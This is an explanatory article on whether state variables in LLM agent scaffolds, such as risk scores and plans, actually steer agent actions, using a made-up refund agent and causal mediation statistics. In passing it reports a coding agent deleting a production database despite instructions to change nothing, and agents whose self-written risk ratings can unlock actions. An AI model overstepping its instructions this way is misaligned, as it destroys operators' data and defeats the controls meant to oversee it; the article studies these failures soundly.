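# Testing whether state variables in agent scaffolds actually steer behaviour

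## State variables in agent scaffolds and the two ways they reach an action

An agent scaffold is the program around a language model that turns it into an agent, which can take actions such as editing a file or paying a customer instead of only producing text. Many scaffolds keep state variables, which are named values that the program stores and updates during a run. Common ones are a confidence score, a risk score, a plan, a list of priorities, a mood and a store of memories. Developers often assume that these values govern what the agent does, so that it holds back when the risk score is high and follows its written plan. An experimenter can test this assumption by changing a variable from outside, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the action changes.

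### What the scaffold does at each turn

A language model by itself is a function from text to text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot act on the outside world. The scaffold supplies the memory and the means to act. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, a near-synonym for scaffold. The smallest of the eleven, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python. Its code puts the instructions and the task into a list of messages, sends the list to the model, runs the commands in the reply, adds their output to the list and repeats. It stops when the model signals that it has finished, or when the run hits a limit on steps, cost or time.

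Larger scaffolds do more between model calls. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such cycle. A set-up phase fixes the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the available tools. At the start of each turn, code assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. The model then produces output, which code classifies as either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the code runs the tool and collects the result. The code then checks whether the context has exceeded its limit and, if so, compresses it before the next turn.

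The model receives only the context the scaffold assembles, and it acts only through what the scaffold then runs. A state variable can therefore affect an action either as text that the scaffold's code inserts into the context, or as a condition in the code that controls which tools the model can use and which of its calls go through.

A scaffold can keep a variable up to date and display it on a developer's dashboard without ever passing it to the model. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, keeps everything that changes during a run in a single object. The object holds fields such as the agent's status, plus an append-only log of events. Some events become messages for the model, but others, including updates to the state fields, stay internal.

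### Variables that real scaffolds carry

The best-known early case is *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of 25 characters in a small town, run on a version of ChatGPT. Whenever a character recorded a new memory, the scaffold asked the model to rate its poignancy from 1 to 10. Cleaning up a room got a 2; asking a crush on a date got an 8. Code then used this importance score in two ways. To pick which memories to show the model, it computed

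score = recency + importance + relevance

with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 per game hour since the last retrieval, so a day without use leaves about 89% of it (0.995 to the power 24) before rescaling. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. The top-ranked memories that fit went into the prompt. The other use was a trigger: once the importance of recent events summed to more than 150, the scaffold had the model draw general conclusions from them. Nineteen events rated 8 are enough for that, against seventy-six rated 2.

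The importance score is a mixed case. The model writes it, and code uses it to select which memories the model reads, but the model still determines what the character does about them. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

Risk scores are now common in agents that can do damage. In OpenHands, the model fills in a security-risk field on each tool call, and a confirmation policy stops calls rated above a set level until the user approves them. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026 the OpenHands toolkit could also combine the model's rating with those of other checkers, some of them simple pattern matchers, and use the highest rating. If a checker breaks, the toolkit counts its rating as high risk.

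Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) proposed a finer-grained method in *CASEL*, but have tried it only in simulation. Their code multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call is wrong by the estimated harm if it is. At a 20% chance of error, a search with a harm of 0.1 scores 0.02, and an irreversible transfer with a harm of 0.9 scores 0.18. The code uses this score and whether the action can be undone to choose between running the call directly, checking it first, trying it in a sandbox and asking a human.

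Agent scaffolds often track confidence alongside risk. In *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026) built a system that diagnoses server failures in stages. One stage outputs a record of each anomaly's type, severity and confidence, and later stages read only the records they have declared in advance. The design also allows the system to call in a human reviewer when confidence falls below a threshold.

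Plans usually take the form of to-do lists. Spring (2026), a Java software project, offers a tool with which the model writes and updates a list of items, each with an identifier, a description and a status. It was inspired by a similar tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, called the Claude Code tool "basically a no-op". Running it changes nothing outside the context, and its only purpose is to keep the agent on track. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven coding agents, also uses a plan, but in its plan mode the code lets the agent write only to the plan file and withholds its normal permissions until the plan has gone through review. The code checks which mode the agent is in, but not whether its later edits follow the plan.

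Mood is rarer and appears mostly in social simulations. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each character three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Conversations change the numbers, and code makes them fade with a half-life of 120 minutes, so a pleasure of −0.8 after a quarrel rises to −0.4 two hours later if nothing else happens. The scaffold matches the numbers against human data to find an emotion label, expands the label into a short description, and puts that description in the prompt instead of the numbers.

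Long-term memory also returns to the model as text, and the scaffolds differ mainly in who writes it. In OpenAI's Codex, a background agent condenses past sessions into memory files without asking for approval. In Google's Gemini CLI, a background agent searches past sessions for reusable skills, and the user reviews its proposals before they take effect.

### The refund agent

A made-up example will make the distinction easier to hold on to. An online shop runs an agent that handles refund claims. A customer wants 400 dollars back for a parcel that, according to the carrier, arrived. It is the customer's third such claim in two months. The scaffold holds three state variables:

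- confidence: 0.55, that the agent has read the case correctly
- risk: 0.9, that the claim is fraudulent
- priorities: avoid paying false claims, then settle honest claims quickly, then keep the customer

The agent must either pay or escalate, which means passing the case to a human employee.

A state variable is enforced when the scaffold's own code branches on it, so that the model cannot override it. For example, a scaffold might contain a rule that escalates when risk exceeds 0.7. If risk is 0.9, the code escalates and the payment never runs, even if the model argues for paying.

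In the advisory version, the scaffold adds the line "risk: 0.9" to the prompt instead of applying a rule. The model reads this line along with the customer's message, the order history and the refund policy, then answers "pay" or "escalate". An advisory variable reaches the action only through this text. The model might follow the line, weigh it against the rest of the prompt, or ignore it and reach the same answer from the order history. The last case is a bypass, which is a route to the action that does not use the variable.

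Commercial platforms let developers either put a state variable in the prompt or branch on it in code. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product directors at Salesforce, show both with a variable that records whether a customer is a VIP. One of their scripts inserts the VIP status into the prompt as a sentence. Another uses it to give VIPs automatic loan approval and everyone else a credit check, without the model making that decision. Salesforce tells developers elsewhere that a prompt instruction to "always run" some action is a suggestion, whereas the same instruction in code runs every time. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) gives similar advice for things that must never happen. Both vendors are giving guidance about their own products, not measuring how often models fail to follow prompt instructions.

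The VIP example also shows that "advisory" and "enforced" describe routes from a variable to an action, and one variable can have both. In the enforced version of the refund agent, a rule acts on risk, but the confidence of 0.55 and the priority list may still be plain text in the prompt. In that case, a developer who reports that "the state variables are enforced" overstates what is enforced.

Even when code uses a risk score to decide whether an action runs, the model may supply that score itself, as it can in OpenHands. The code then lets a model that writes 0.6 make the payment. Salesforce warns against this and says never to let the model set a variable that unlocks an action. In its bank transfer example, code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit before setting a variable that marks the request as valid. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer action out of the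 list of tools the model receives, so the model can't call it.

### Accurate, correlated, steering

Someone who says that the risk score "works" could mean any of three things.

They could mean that the score is accurate, in which case about nine in ten of the claims that scored 0.9 should turn out to be fraudulent. They could mean that it correlates with the action, so that the agent escalates claims with high scores more often than claims with low ones. Or they could mean that it steers the agent, so that changing only the score on a given claim changes what the agent does in the direction that the word "risk" implies.

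A score's accuracy is separate from its effect on behaviour. Replacing the risk score in the enforced version with a random number would destroy its accuracy, but it would steer the agent as firmly as before. In the advisory version, the score could forecast fraud very well without the model ever using it.

Correlation misleads people because it is what logs contain. Suppose the advisory agent has handled 1,000 claims. Two hundred looked suspicious and scored 0.9, and the agent escalated 190 of them (95%). The other 800 looked ordinary and scored 0.2, and it escalated 24 (3%). This difference doesn't show that the score drives the decision, because the agent may be responding to whatever made the claims look suspicious.

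But two different agents would produce this same log. One reads the risk line and acts on it. The other ignores the line and escalates because the parcel arrived and this is the customer's third claim. The facts of the case produced the score and may also have produced the decision, which statisticians call confounding. We can tell the agents apart by changing the line to "risk: 0.2" in the 200 suspicious claims and leaving the facts as they were. The agent that relies on the line then escalates about 6 of them, while the agent that relies on the facts still escalates about 190. The drop in escalations, about 184 for the first agent and none for the second, is the causal effect of the variable.

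A longer log does not help, since it only estimates the 95% and the 3% more precisely. Comparing claims with identical facts doesn't help much either. If the score comes from the facts, these claims have identical scores and there is nothing to compare. If their scores differ, something else caused the difference, perhaps the tone of the customer's message, which the model could also read. The exception is a score that varied by pure chance, which gives the log an accidental experiment.

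The action can also influence the state variable. In OpenHands, the model writes the risk rating as a field of the tool call being rated, so it may have chosen the action first and then written a rating to match. High ratings would still correlate with cautious actions in the log, even though the rating had not influenced the action.

### From decorative to governing

Steering comes in degrees. Suppose one suspicious claim goes through the advisory agent 100 times with "risk: 0.9" and 100 times with "risk: 0.2".

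If the agent escalates 95 times under both lines and under a meaningless line such as "risk: ####", the variable is decorative, because its content affects the action no more than a meaningless block of the same form does. If the count falls from 95 to 60 when the value drops, the variable is influential, meaning that it shifts the action in the right direction but other parts of the input can outweigh it. If the count falls from 100 to 0 on every kind of claim within the agent's remit, the variable is governing, meaning that its value determines the action whatever else the prompt contains.

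The meaningless line is there because a variable's presence can affect behaviour even when its value does not. An agent might escalate 70 times with no risk line and 95 times with any risk line, because the word "risk" makes the model more careful. Deleting the line would then change the agent's behaviour, even though the number on it has no effect. The same question applies to the to-do list in Claude Code. LangChain's term "no-op" describes what the tool does in code, but leaves open whether the items on the list affect the work or whether writing any list would do as well.

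Not all enforced variables are at the governing end. Under the 0.7 rule, the risk score matters only when it crosses the threshold, so lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing. The rule also covers only the actions that the programmer attached it to. If the refund agent has a second, unguarded tool that issues store credit, a customer with a risk score of 0.9 can still receive 400 dollars of credit. An advisory variable could turn out to be governing on every claim anyone tries. The evidence for that would come from the trials, whereas for the 0.7 rule a programmer can read the line of code and then look for tools that bypass it.

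## Four views on whether the variables govern behaviour

Builders and researchers disagree about how strongly advisory variables usually steer an agent, and about how much an experiment can reveal. Some expect a model to use any clear value it reads. Others expect it to treat the value as one more hint. Some want code to make the decision instead of the model, and some distrust the experiments. One person can hold several of these views, but they lead to different predictions about the refund agent.

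### Explicit state makes an agent steerable

One group that holds this view practises schema-guided reasoning, in which the model must fill in a fixed form, called a schema, before giving its decision. *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM* (2025) credits the technique to Rinat Abdullin. It responds to a common complaint that agents which work in demonstrations skip reasoning steps and give inconsistent answers in production. Developers write the steps into a schema and use software to restrict the model's output to text that fits it. A refund agent built this way could not choose "pay" or "escalate" without first writing something in the fields for delivery status, past claims and risk.

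The software guarantees that the fields are filled in, but not that the agent's decision follows from them. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) explains why the decision should follow. Models lose track of instructions in long conversations and recall best what is near the end of their context. Filling in a field for the applicable guidelines makes the model restate the relevant rule just before it acts. In the paper's customer-service tests, agents with such forms did somewhat better than agents that reasoned freely. The tests evaluated the form as a whole, so they don't show whether a different answer in one field would have changed what the agent did.

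The other group builds stateful agents, which carry stored information from one session to the next. Letta's *Memory Blocks* describes a platform that divides the context into blocks, each with a label, a value and a size limit. Both the agent and the developer can rewrite the blocks, and the developer can make a block read-only. Letta says this gives developers "greater control over agent behavior". The blocks are advisory, since they enter the prompt as text. *Stateful Agents*, an essay on Tim Kellogg's website, goes further and argues that an agent's state defines it more than its model does, since agents with the same model diverge once they have stored different things. It acknowledges that models also drift back towards what their training makes natural, but argues that strong enough outside information can overcome this.

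People can also inspect and correct explicit state. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) keeps a compact record of what the agent has tried, what it has found and how much budget it has used, so that a developer can see why it stopped or carried on. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier work has consistently found that agents perform better when their decision structure is explicit than when it is implicit in the model's reasoning. In the refund shop, an employee who knows that thieves have been active on the customer's street could lower the 0.9 before the agent acts, which is possible only because the model's judgement is written down.

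This view is most plausible for the scaffold in *SKILL.state* (2026). At each step the model writes its reasoning, an update to a structured state, and an action. The scaffold checks and applies the update, then permanently discards the reasoning. For a set of hacking exercises, the state has only five fields, including the flags found so far and the hypotheses tested. If step ten needs a conclusion from the reasoning at step three, it must get it from those fields. But the model produces the update and the action together, so its reasoning can still shape that step's action without going through the state. The closest experimental support is *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026), which found that actions followed the decisive field when nothing else in the prompt determined them.

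### Variables are context that the model may use

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) call the forms in schema-guided reasoning "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. For example, the risk score would be a mediator if the facts of a claim affected the decision through the score.

The argument depends on the model being able to bypass the refund agent's risk score. If the score came from facts that are also in the prompt, it adds no information for a model good enough to judge those facts itself. On ordinary claims, either the score or the facts would lead the model to escalate.

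This would explain why forms and scores look effective in everyday use. A record of matching forms and decisions, like the log of 1,000 refund claims, is consistent with either route. When Somov and colleagues edited the forms, models whose decisions had matched their own forms often failed to follow the edited ones.

Showing that the model "knows" a variable's value also does little to show that the value governs behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a simple grid world and found that task-relevant information could remain available inside the model even when the agent acted poorly. It also found that edits to the agent's reasoning text strongly redirected its action preferences. Text can therefore steer behaviour, and holders of this view expect state variables to do so too. But a line that the scaffold inserts among many others may have less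 influence than reasoning the model has just written.

On this view, a more capable model would not necessarily be easier to steer. It may read the risk line more reliably, but it also relies on the line less because it can assess the claim directly. The score should have more influence when it carries information that the model can't get from the rest of the prompt, such as a match in an outside fraud database.

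### Authority belongs in code

A third camp argues that developers should not rely on models to follow the variables, so how often models do so matters little. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and has no guarantees. Baracaldo calls rules written into a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. They are tempting because anyone can write any rule into a prompt, and the result looks like a control. In Baracaldo's example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access rule on the database would have blocked the command regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

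The blogger brian offers a rule of thumb in *agents need control flow, not more prompts*: a developer who resorts to writing MANDATORY or DO NOT SKIP has reached the limit of prompting. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that agents don't always act on their own judgements. Most of the agents in the study kept using a search tool after judging its results useless, until the scaffold enforced a stopping rule.

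The model still proposes actions under this arrangement. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls it "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority". A trusted layer receives each proposal, looks up the security-relevant facts again from authoritative sources, and decides whether the action is still allowed. In the refund shop, code would check the carrier's record and the claim history at the moment of payment instead of trusting a score stored earlier in the run. *LoopSkill* (2026) divides the work similarly for coding agents, leaving the model to interpret the problem and choose a repair while code handles version numbers, identifiers and file paths. Dex (2025) reaches the same split from practice in *12 Factor Agents*, which treats a tool call as only structured output that the developer's code can run, hold for approval or handle in some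 other way. The idea is older than language models. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) traces it to Simplex, a line of control engineering that pairs a high-performance but untrusted controller with a trusted safety mechanism.

Developers can also choose how much to leave to the model for each decision. Salesforce's *Agent Script* describes three versions of a returns agent, ranging from a fixed sequence to one in which the model chooses the order of steps and fills in nearly all the inputs. All three have the same kind of gate as the bank transfer example, which here checks whether the order is eligible for return. A developer can test this gate without calling a model, because the same values always produce the same list of available actions.

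Some rules are hard to handle this way. Baracaldo accepts that "prevent sycophancy" has no exact definition and can only be softly enforced. The refund agent's priority to "keep the customer" has the same problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that developers can still make many vague instructions precise. "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit, but an authorisation layer can add one, along with a list of permitted operations and an expiry time.

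A worse problem is that code acts on a meaningless value just as it would on a meaningful one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that mechanical checks should overrule a model's approval and never the reverse, but it also reports a case where a mechanical check went wrong even though all the code ran as written. A model was grading software from 1 to 5, and an optimiser replaced its whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader stopped producing ratings, so the scaffold silently filled in a 3 every time. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the old ratings, so the measured error fell and the selection code promoted the broken prompt.

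### The test can change what it tests

The remaining view concerns the experiments themselves. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a report from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that interventions can alter the causal relations they are meant to measure. A model might rely on a value in ordinary runs but work around it when an edit makes it look wrong. The experimenter would then see no effect and wrongly conclude that the value had never mattered.

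In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) explain how this can happen when experimenters edit a model's reasoning by hand. The model might rarely have written the inserted sentence at that point, and it may ignore or correct it. If the experimenter deletes a sentence instead, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. These responses make the sentence look less influential than it was. The alternative they propose is resampling. The model generates many continuations from the same point, and the experimenter keeps one that happens to express the wanted content.

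Interventions on models' internals have a related problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push a network's internal states outside their natural range. Canby, Davies and colleagues find in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that there is a trade-off between changing the target property thoroughly and leaving other properties alone. The refund agent presents a similar trade-off in plain text. Changing its score from "0.9" to "0.2" leaves everything else alone, but any note that calls the claim suspicious will still carry the old assessment. Rewriting the notes as well removes that assessment but changes much more than the score.

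It is less clear how far the worry extends from reasoning to state variables. The scaffold writes the risk line, and the agent regularly sees both high and low scores, so "risk: 0.2" is strange only beside facts that conflict with it, such as a third claim in two months on a parcel that the carrier delivered. But an experiment that holds the facts fixed and changes the score creates that combination.

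Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models detect edits to their reasoning only modestly well and struggle to identify what changed. This makes it less likely that models routinely recognise tampering and adjust to it. But a model could still give less weight to a number that fits badly with its surroundings, even if it can't report that someone changed it.

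### What each view predicts

The four views include no predictions about a refund agent, but they imply some for three tests. The experimenter removes the risk line, edits it on a claim whose facts could support either decision, or shows "risk: 0.2" beside facts that point clearly to fraud. For the view that authority belongs in code, the table gives separate predictions for a score in the prompt and a score that the 0.7 rule checks.

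| View | Risk line removed | Score edited, facts ambiguous | "Risk: 0.2" beside clear signs of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit state makes an agent steerable | Decisions become less consistent | The decision moves with the score | The agent pays, in line with the score |
| Variables are context | Little changes if the facts behind the score remain | The decision often moves with the score, but not always | The agent usually escalates, in line with the facts |
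| Authority belongs in code | Prompt: no guarantee. Code: the programmer's rule for missing values applies | Prompt: no guarantee. Code: the block on payment depends only on whether the score exceeds 0.7 | Prompt: no guarantee. Code: the rule does not block payment, whatever the facts |
| The test can change what it tests | A change may come from the altered prompt, and a lack of change from a backup route | The effect depends on how natural the edit looks | The agent may discount the score here even if it relies on it in ordinary runs |

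The last column distinguishes the views most clearly, but it is also where following the variable is least desirable. A shop would want its agent to escalate an obvious fraud even if the score is low. An agent that does so shows that the score does not govern its behaviour, but it may also be using good judgement.

### Where the views part

The dispute between "steerable" and "context" is partly about what the prompt contains. Jia's and Somov and colleagues' results can both be right, because a model may follow a field that alone determines the answer and neglect the same kind of field when the input provides another way to reach it. A developer therefore has to check whether the agent's prompt contains enough to decide without the variable, as the refund agent's does. Removing the order history would make the score harder to bypass, but the agent would then be unable to notice when the score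 was wrong.

Advocates of code disagree with both over how much reliability counts as control. If the agent follows the risk line on 99 of every 100 high-risk claims, someone who builds with schemas could fairly call it steerable, while Baracaldo would still call this soft enforcement. How much the difference matters in practice depends on what causes the failures. If they are random, the shop pays out 400 dollars once per hundred such claims. If a certain wording in the customer's message causes them, fraudsters can learn it and use it every time.

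Sceptics about testing and supporters of the "context" view disagree about what a failed edit means. If the agent still escalates after the score is edited from 0.9 to 0.2, supporters of the context view conclude that it was bypassing the score all along, while the sceptics think the edit itself may have caused the result. More natural edits would help to tell these explanations apart. If the agent follows the score once the edit fits its surroundings, the sceptics have a point, but if it keeps escalating, an existing bypass becomes the better explanation. This dispute doesn't affect tests of the 0.7 rule itself, because a line of code that compares two numbers has no backup route and doesn't check whether either number is plausible.

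## What a causal test of a state variable measures

"The effect of the risk score" on the refund agent can mean several different quantities, and one experiment rarely estimates all of them. Statisticians worked out a formula for each, for problems such as drug trials and hiring disputes. Agents are easier to study because a developer can rerun the same case as often as needed.

### The causal graph of one step

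In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B even if nothing else changes. One turn of the advisory refund agent needs three arrows. One runs from the facts of the case to the risk score, because the scaffold computes the score from the carrier's record and the claim history. Another runs from the score to the action, through the line in the prompt. The third, the bypass, runs directly from the facts to the action. Chance also affects the action, since a model picks its words partly at random and may answer "pay" on one run and "escalate" on the next.

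*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) presents a similar graph for simulated agents in small grid worlds, with the agent's memory as a separate node. In its simulator, an experimenter could rewind a run to any earlier point, change one thing, and play the run forward again.

Drawing the graph for a real scaffold shows where an experimenter can intervene. To change the score that the model reads, the experimenter must edit it after the scaffold writes it and before the model call. When a model writes a rating and an action in the same reply, as in OpenHands, the experimenter can't change the rating before the model writes that action. Editing the rating afterwards tests only the code that checks it.

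### Setting a value instead of observing it

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the scaffold tells the model only whether the risk is high or low. Call a claim dangerous if its facts point to fraud and benign if they don't. The agent escalates at these invented rates:

| | Risk field high | Risk field low |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous claim | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Benign claim | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In normal operation the scaffold marks every dangerous claim high and every benign claim low, so the log contains only the 0.80 and the 0.10. The difference of 0.70 makes the field look decisive, but the log has no dangerous claims marked low or benign claims marked high. An experimenter has to create those cases.

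Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the operator "do" to distinguish setting a value from observing it. P(escalate | risk = low) is the escalation rate among claims that the scaffold itself marked low. These are all benign, so the rate is 0.10. P(escalate | do(risk = low)) is the rate when the experimenter marks every claim low, regardless of its facts. If half the shop's claims are dangerous, this rate is 0.42, the average of 0.74 for dangerous claims and 0.10 for benign ones.

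Setting the field removes the arrow from the facts to the field, because the experimenter now decides its value, and leaves the other two arrows in place. Marking every claim high would give an escalation rate of 0.49, so the field changes the rate by 0.07 on average, a tenth of the difference in the log. Somov and colleagues intervened in the same way when they replaced a model's completed form with an edited one and left the input unchanged.

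### Total, direct and indirect effects

A developer may also want to know how much of the 0.70 gap between dangerous and benign claims is mediated by the field. Pearl explains mediation with a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

The total effect is the drug's whole effect, given the patients' usual aspirin habits. The controlled direct effect is what the drug does when everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is what the drug does when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect, without the drug, of each patient taking as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

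In the refund shop, the facts of the case play the part of the drug and the risk field plays the part of the aspirin. Let Y(x, m) be the average escalation rate on claims of type x when the experimenter sets the field to m, and let M(x) be the value the scaffold would normally give the field on such a claim. Then:

- total effect = Y(dangerous, M(dangerous)) − Y(benign, M(benign)) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
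- controlled direct effect at m = Y(dangerous, m) − Y(benign, m), which is 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64 with the field low and 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62 with it high
- natural direct effect = Y(dangerous, M(benign)) − Y(benign, M(benign)) = 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64
- natural indirect effect = Y(benign, M(dangerous)) − Y(benign, M(benign)) = 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08

Most of the gap therefore comes from the model reading the facts for itself.

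According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl adopted their definition under the new name. The effect is hard to measure in human patients, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that a language model doesn't have this problem, since an experimenter can run it on the same input under any intervention.

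Vig and colleagues' study was an early use of mediation analysis on language models. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then looked for the neurons and attention heads (small components of the network) that carried this change, by giving each the value it would have had under the other sentence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a related analysis to separate changes in a model's confidence from changes in how it acts on that confidence. A state variable in a prompt is easier to work with than a neuron, because the developer can read it and overwrite it as text.

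### Why the parts do not add up

The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.72, although the total is 0.70. The missing −0.02 is an interaction, which arises because the field matters slightly less on dangerous claims (0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06) than on benign ones (0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08). *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula, which comes from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele:

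interaction = Y(dangerous, M(dangerous)) − Y(benign, M(dangerous)) − Y(dangerous, M(benign)) + Y(benign, M(benign))

With the refund agent's numbers, this is 0.80 − 0.18 − 0.74 + 0.10 = −0.02.

The interaction is small here but can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. Neither works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. A refund agent could behave the same way if it escalated only when the facts looked suspicious and the field was also high. A developer who raised the field only on benign claims would see no change and wrongly conclude that the field has no effect, so the test needs both benign and suspicious claims.

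The natural indirect effect also depends on how accurately the scaffold sets the field. Suppose the scaffold sets it to high for 90% of dangerous claims and 15% of benign ones. The indirect effect falls from 0.08 to 0.08 × (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.06, although the model responds to the field as before. If the scaffold set the field at random, the indirect effect would be zero, even in the enforced version of the agent, where the field would still steer behaviour.

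To find out whether a variable steers, a developer therefore needs to measure the effect of changing the field while holding the facts fixed, Y(x, high) − Y(x, low). Here it is 0.06 on dangerous claims and 0.08 on benign ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend a test of this kind for agents in the middle of a run. The experimenter freezes the agent's environment, changes only the history that the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the result as a controlled direct effect of what the agent is shown.

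### How many runs it takes

Small effects are easy to confuse with chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two set-ups of a coding agent and found one ahead by 0.054, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 after three runs of each. Setting the model's temperature to 0 removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but scores can still vary. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 coding-agent runs in which scores at that setting had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points.

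Suppose the developer runs 200 separate claims in each cell of the refund table. The standard error of the 0.08 difference is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.034

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.01 to 0.15. The field might have almost no effect on benign claims, or it might more than double the escalation rate. For the 0.06 effect on dangerous claims, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.14, which includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would require about 770 runs per cell.

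Paired runs reduce this uncertainty. The developer runs each claim twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's chance choices, and changes only the field. Suppose 200 benign claims give these results:

| Outcome of the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Escalates under both values | 19 |
| Escalates only when the field is high | 17 |
| Escalates only when the field is low | 1 |
| Pays under both values | 163 |

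The rates are still 36 in 200 and 20 in 200, or 0.18 and 0.10. But the difference now depends only on the 18 pairs in which the action changed, so the standard error falls to about 0.020 and the 95% interval narrows to between 0.04 and 0.12. Unpaired runs would need about 570 claims per cell to match that precision. McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the 17 pairs that changed in one direction with the 1 that changed in the other. If the field had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 7,000 experiments.

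Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, explain the gain with a formula:

variance with separate randomness = variance with shared randomness + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when both runs tend to come out the same way. In a comparison of different models on the same prompts, sharing the random numbers cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The same reasoning applies to one model with two versions of a prompt, but the gain will probably be smaller if the agent writes pages of reasoning first, because the two texts soon diverge. With some hosted models, the developer can't control the randomness. Pairing by claim still helps there, since hard claims are hard under both values of the field.

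Running the same claim 200 times gives a precise answer about that claim but little information about other customers' claims, so it can't replace running 200 different claims.

### What each intervention isolates

A developer can change a variable in several ways, and each one leaves different things in place.

| Intervention | On the refund agent | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the risk line | The line's presence and content together |
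| Blank | Keep "risk:" with nothing after it | The content, with the label still in place |
| Scramble | Write "risk: ####" | Meaningful content, with length and format kept |
| Swap | Copy in the score from another claim | Content specific to this claim, using a value the scaffold really produced |
| Set | Write "risk: 0.2" | The effect of one chosen value |
| Sweep | Try 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 | The direction of the response and any thresholds |
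| Irrelevant cue | Change the claim's reference number | How often the action changes for no good reason |

Removal is the simplest intervention and the hardest to interpret. In a removal test, called an ablation, researchers take out one component and rerun the system with everything else unchanged. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing whole steps from an agent's run because this creates a condition the system would never normally meet. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and replays the agent from that point. This is easier to defend because a list of nine results is still ordinary. Removing a risk line creates an ordinary condition only if the scaffold sometimes omits that line.

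Blanking or scrambling a variable provides a sham control, in which the variable keeps its place and format but carries no usable content. For longer variables, such as a plan or a memory, the control should also match the original's length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe placebo histories that have as many turns and tokens (the units of text a model reads) as the original but inert content. In one check, Jia padded the prompts for each event to the same number of tokens.

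Swapping keeps the value itself realistic. Copying a dangerous claim's field into a benign claim is also the intervention that the natural indirect effect requires. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* swapped the opening of the agent's reasoning, rather than a stored variable, from one decision into another, and the agent's forced choice of action tended to follow the transplanted text.

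Unlike a test of only two values, a sweep can locate the threshold of the 0.7 rule in code and show whether an advisory agent responds gradually, reacts only to very high scores, or becomes less cautious somewhere in the middle of the range.

The irrelevant cue shows how easily the agent changes its mind. *ReplayLens* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn from a record of past actions and outcomes. It renames the actions consistently, both in the record and in the menu of choices, which should make no difference once the names are translated back. It also reassigns outcomes to different actions, which should make a difference if the agent uses the record. Jia combines the two kinds of change in a single score:

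score = share of correct actions after a relevant change − share of needless changes after an irrelevant one

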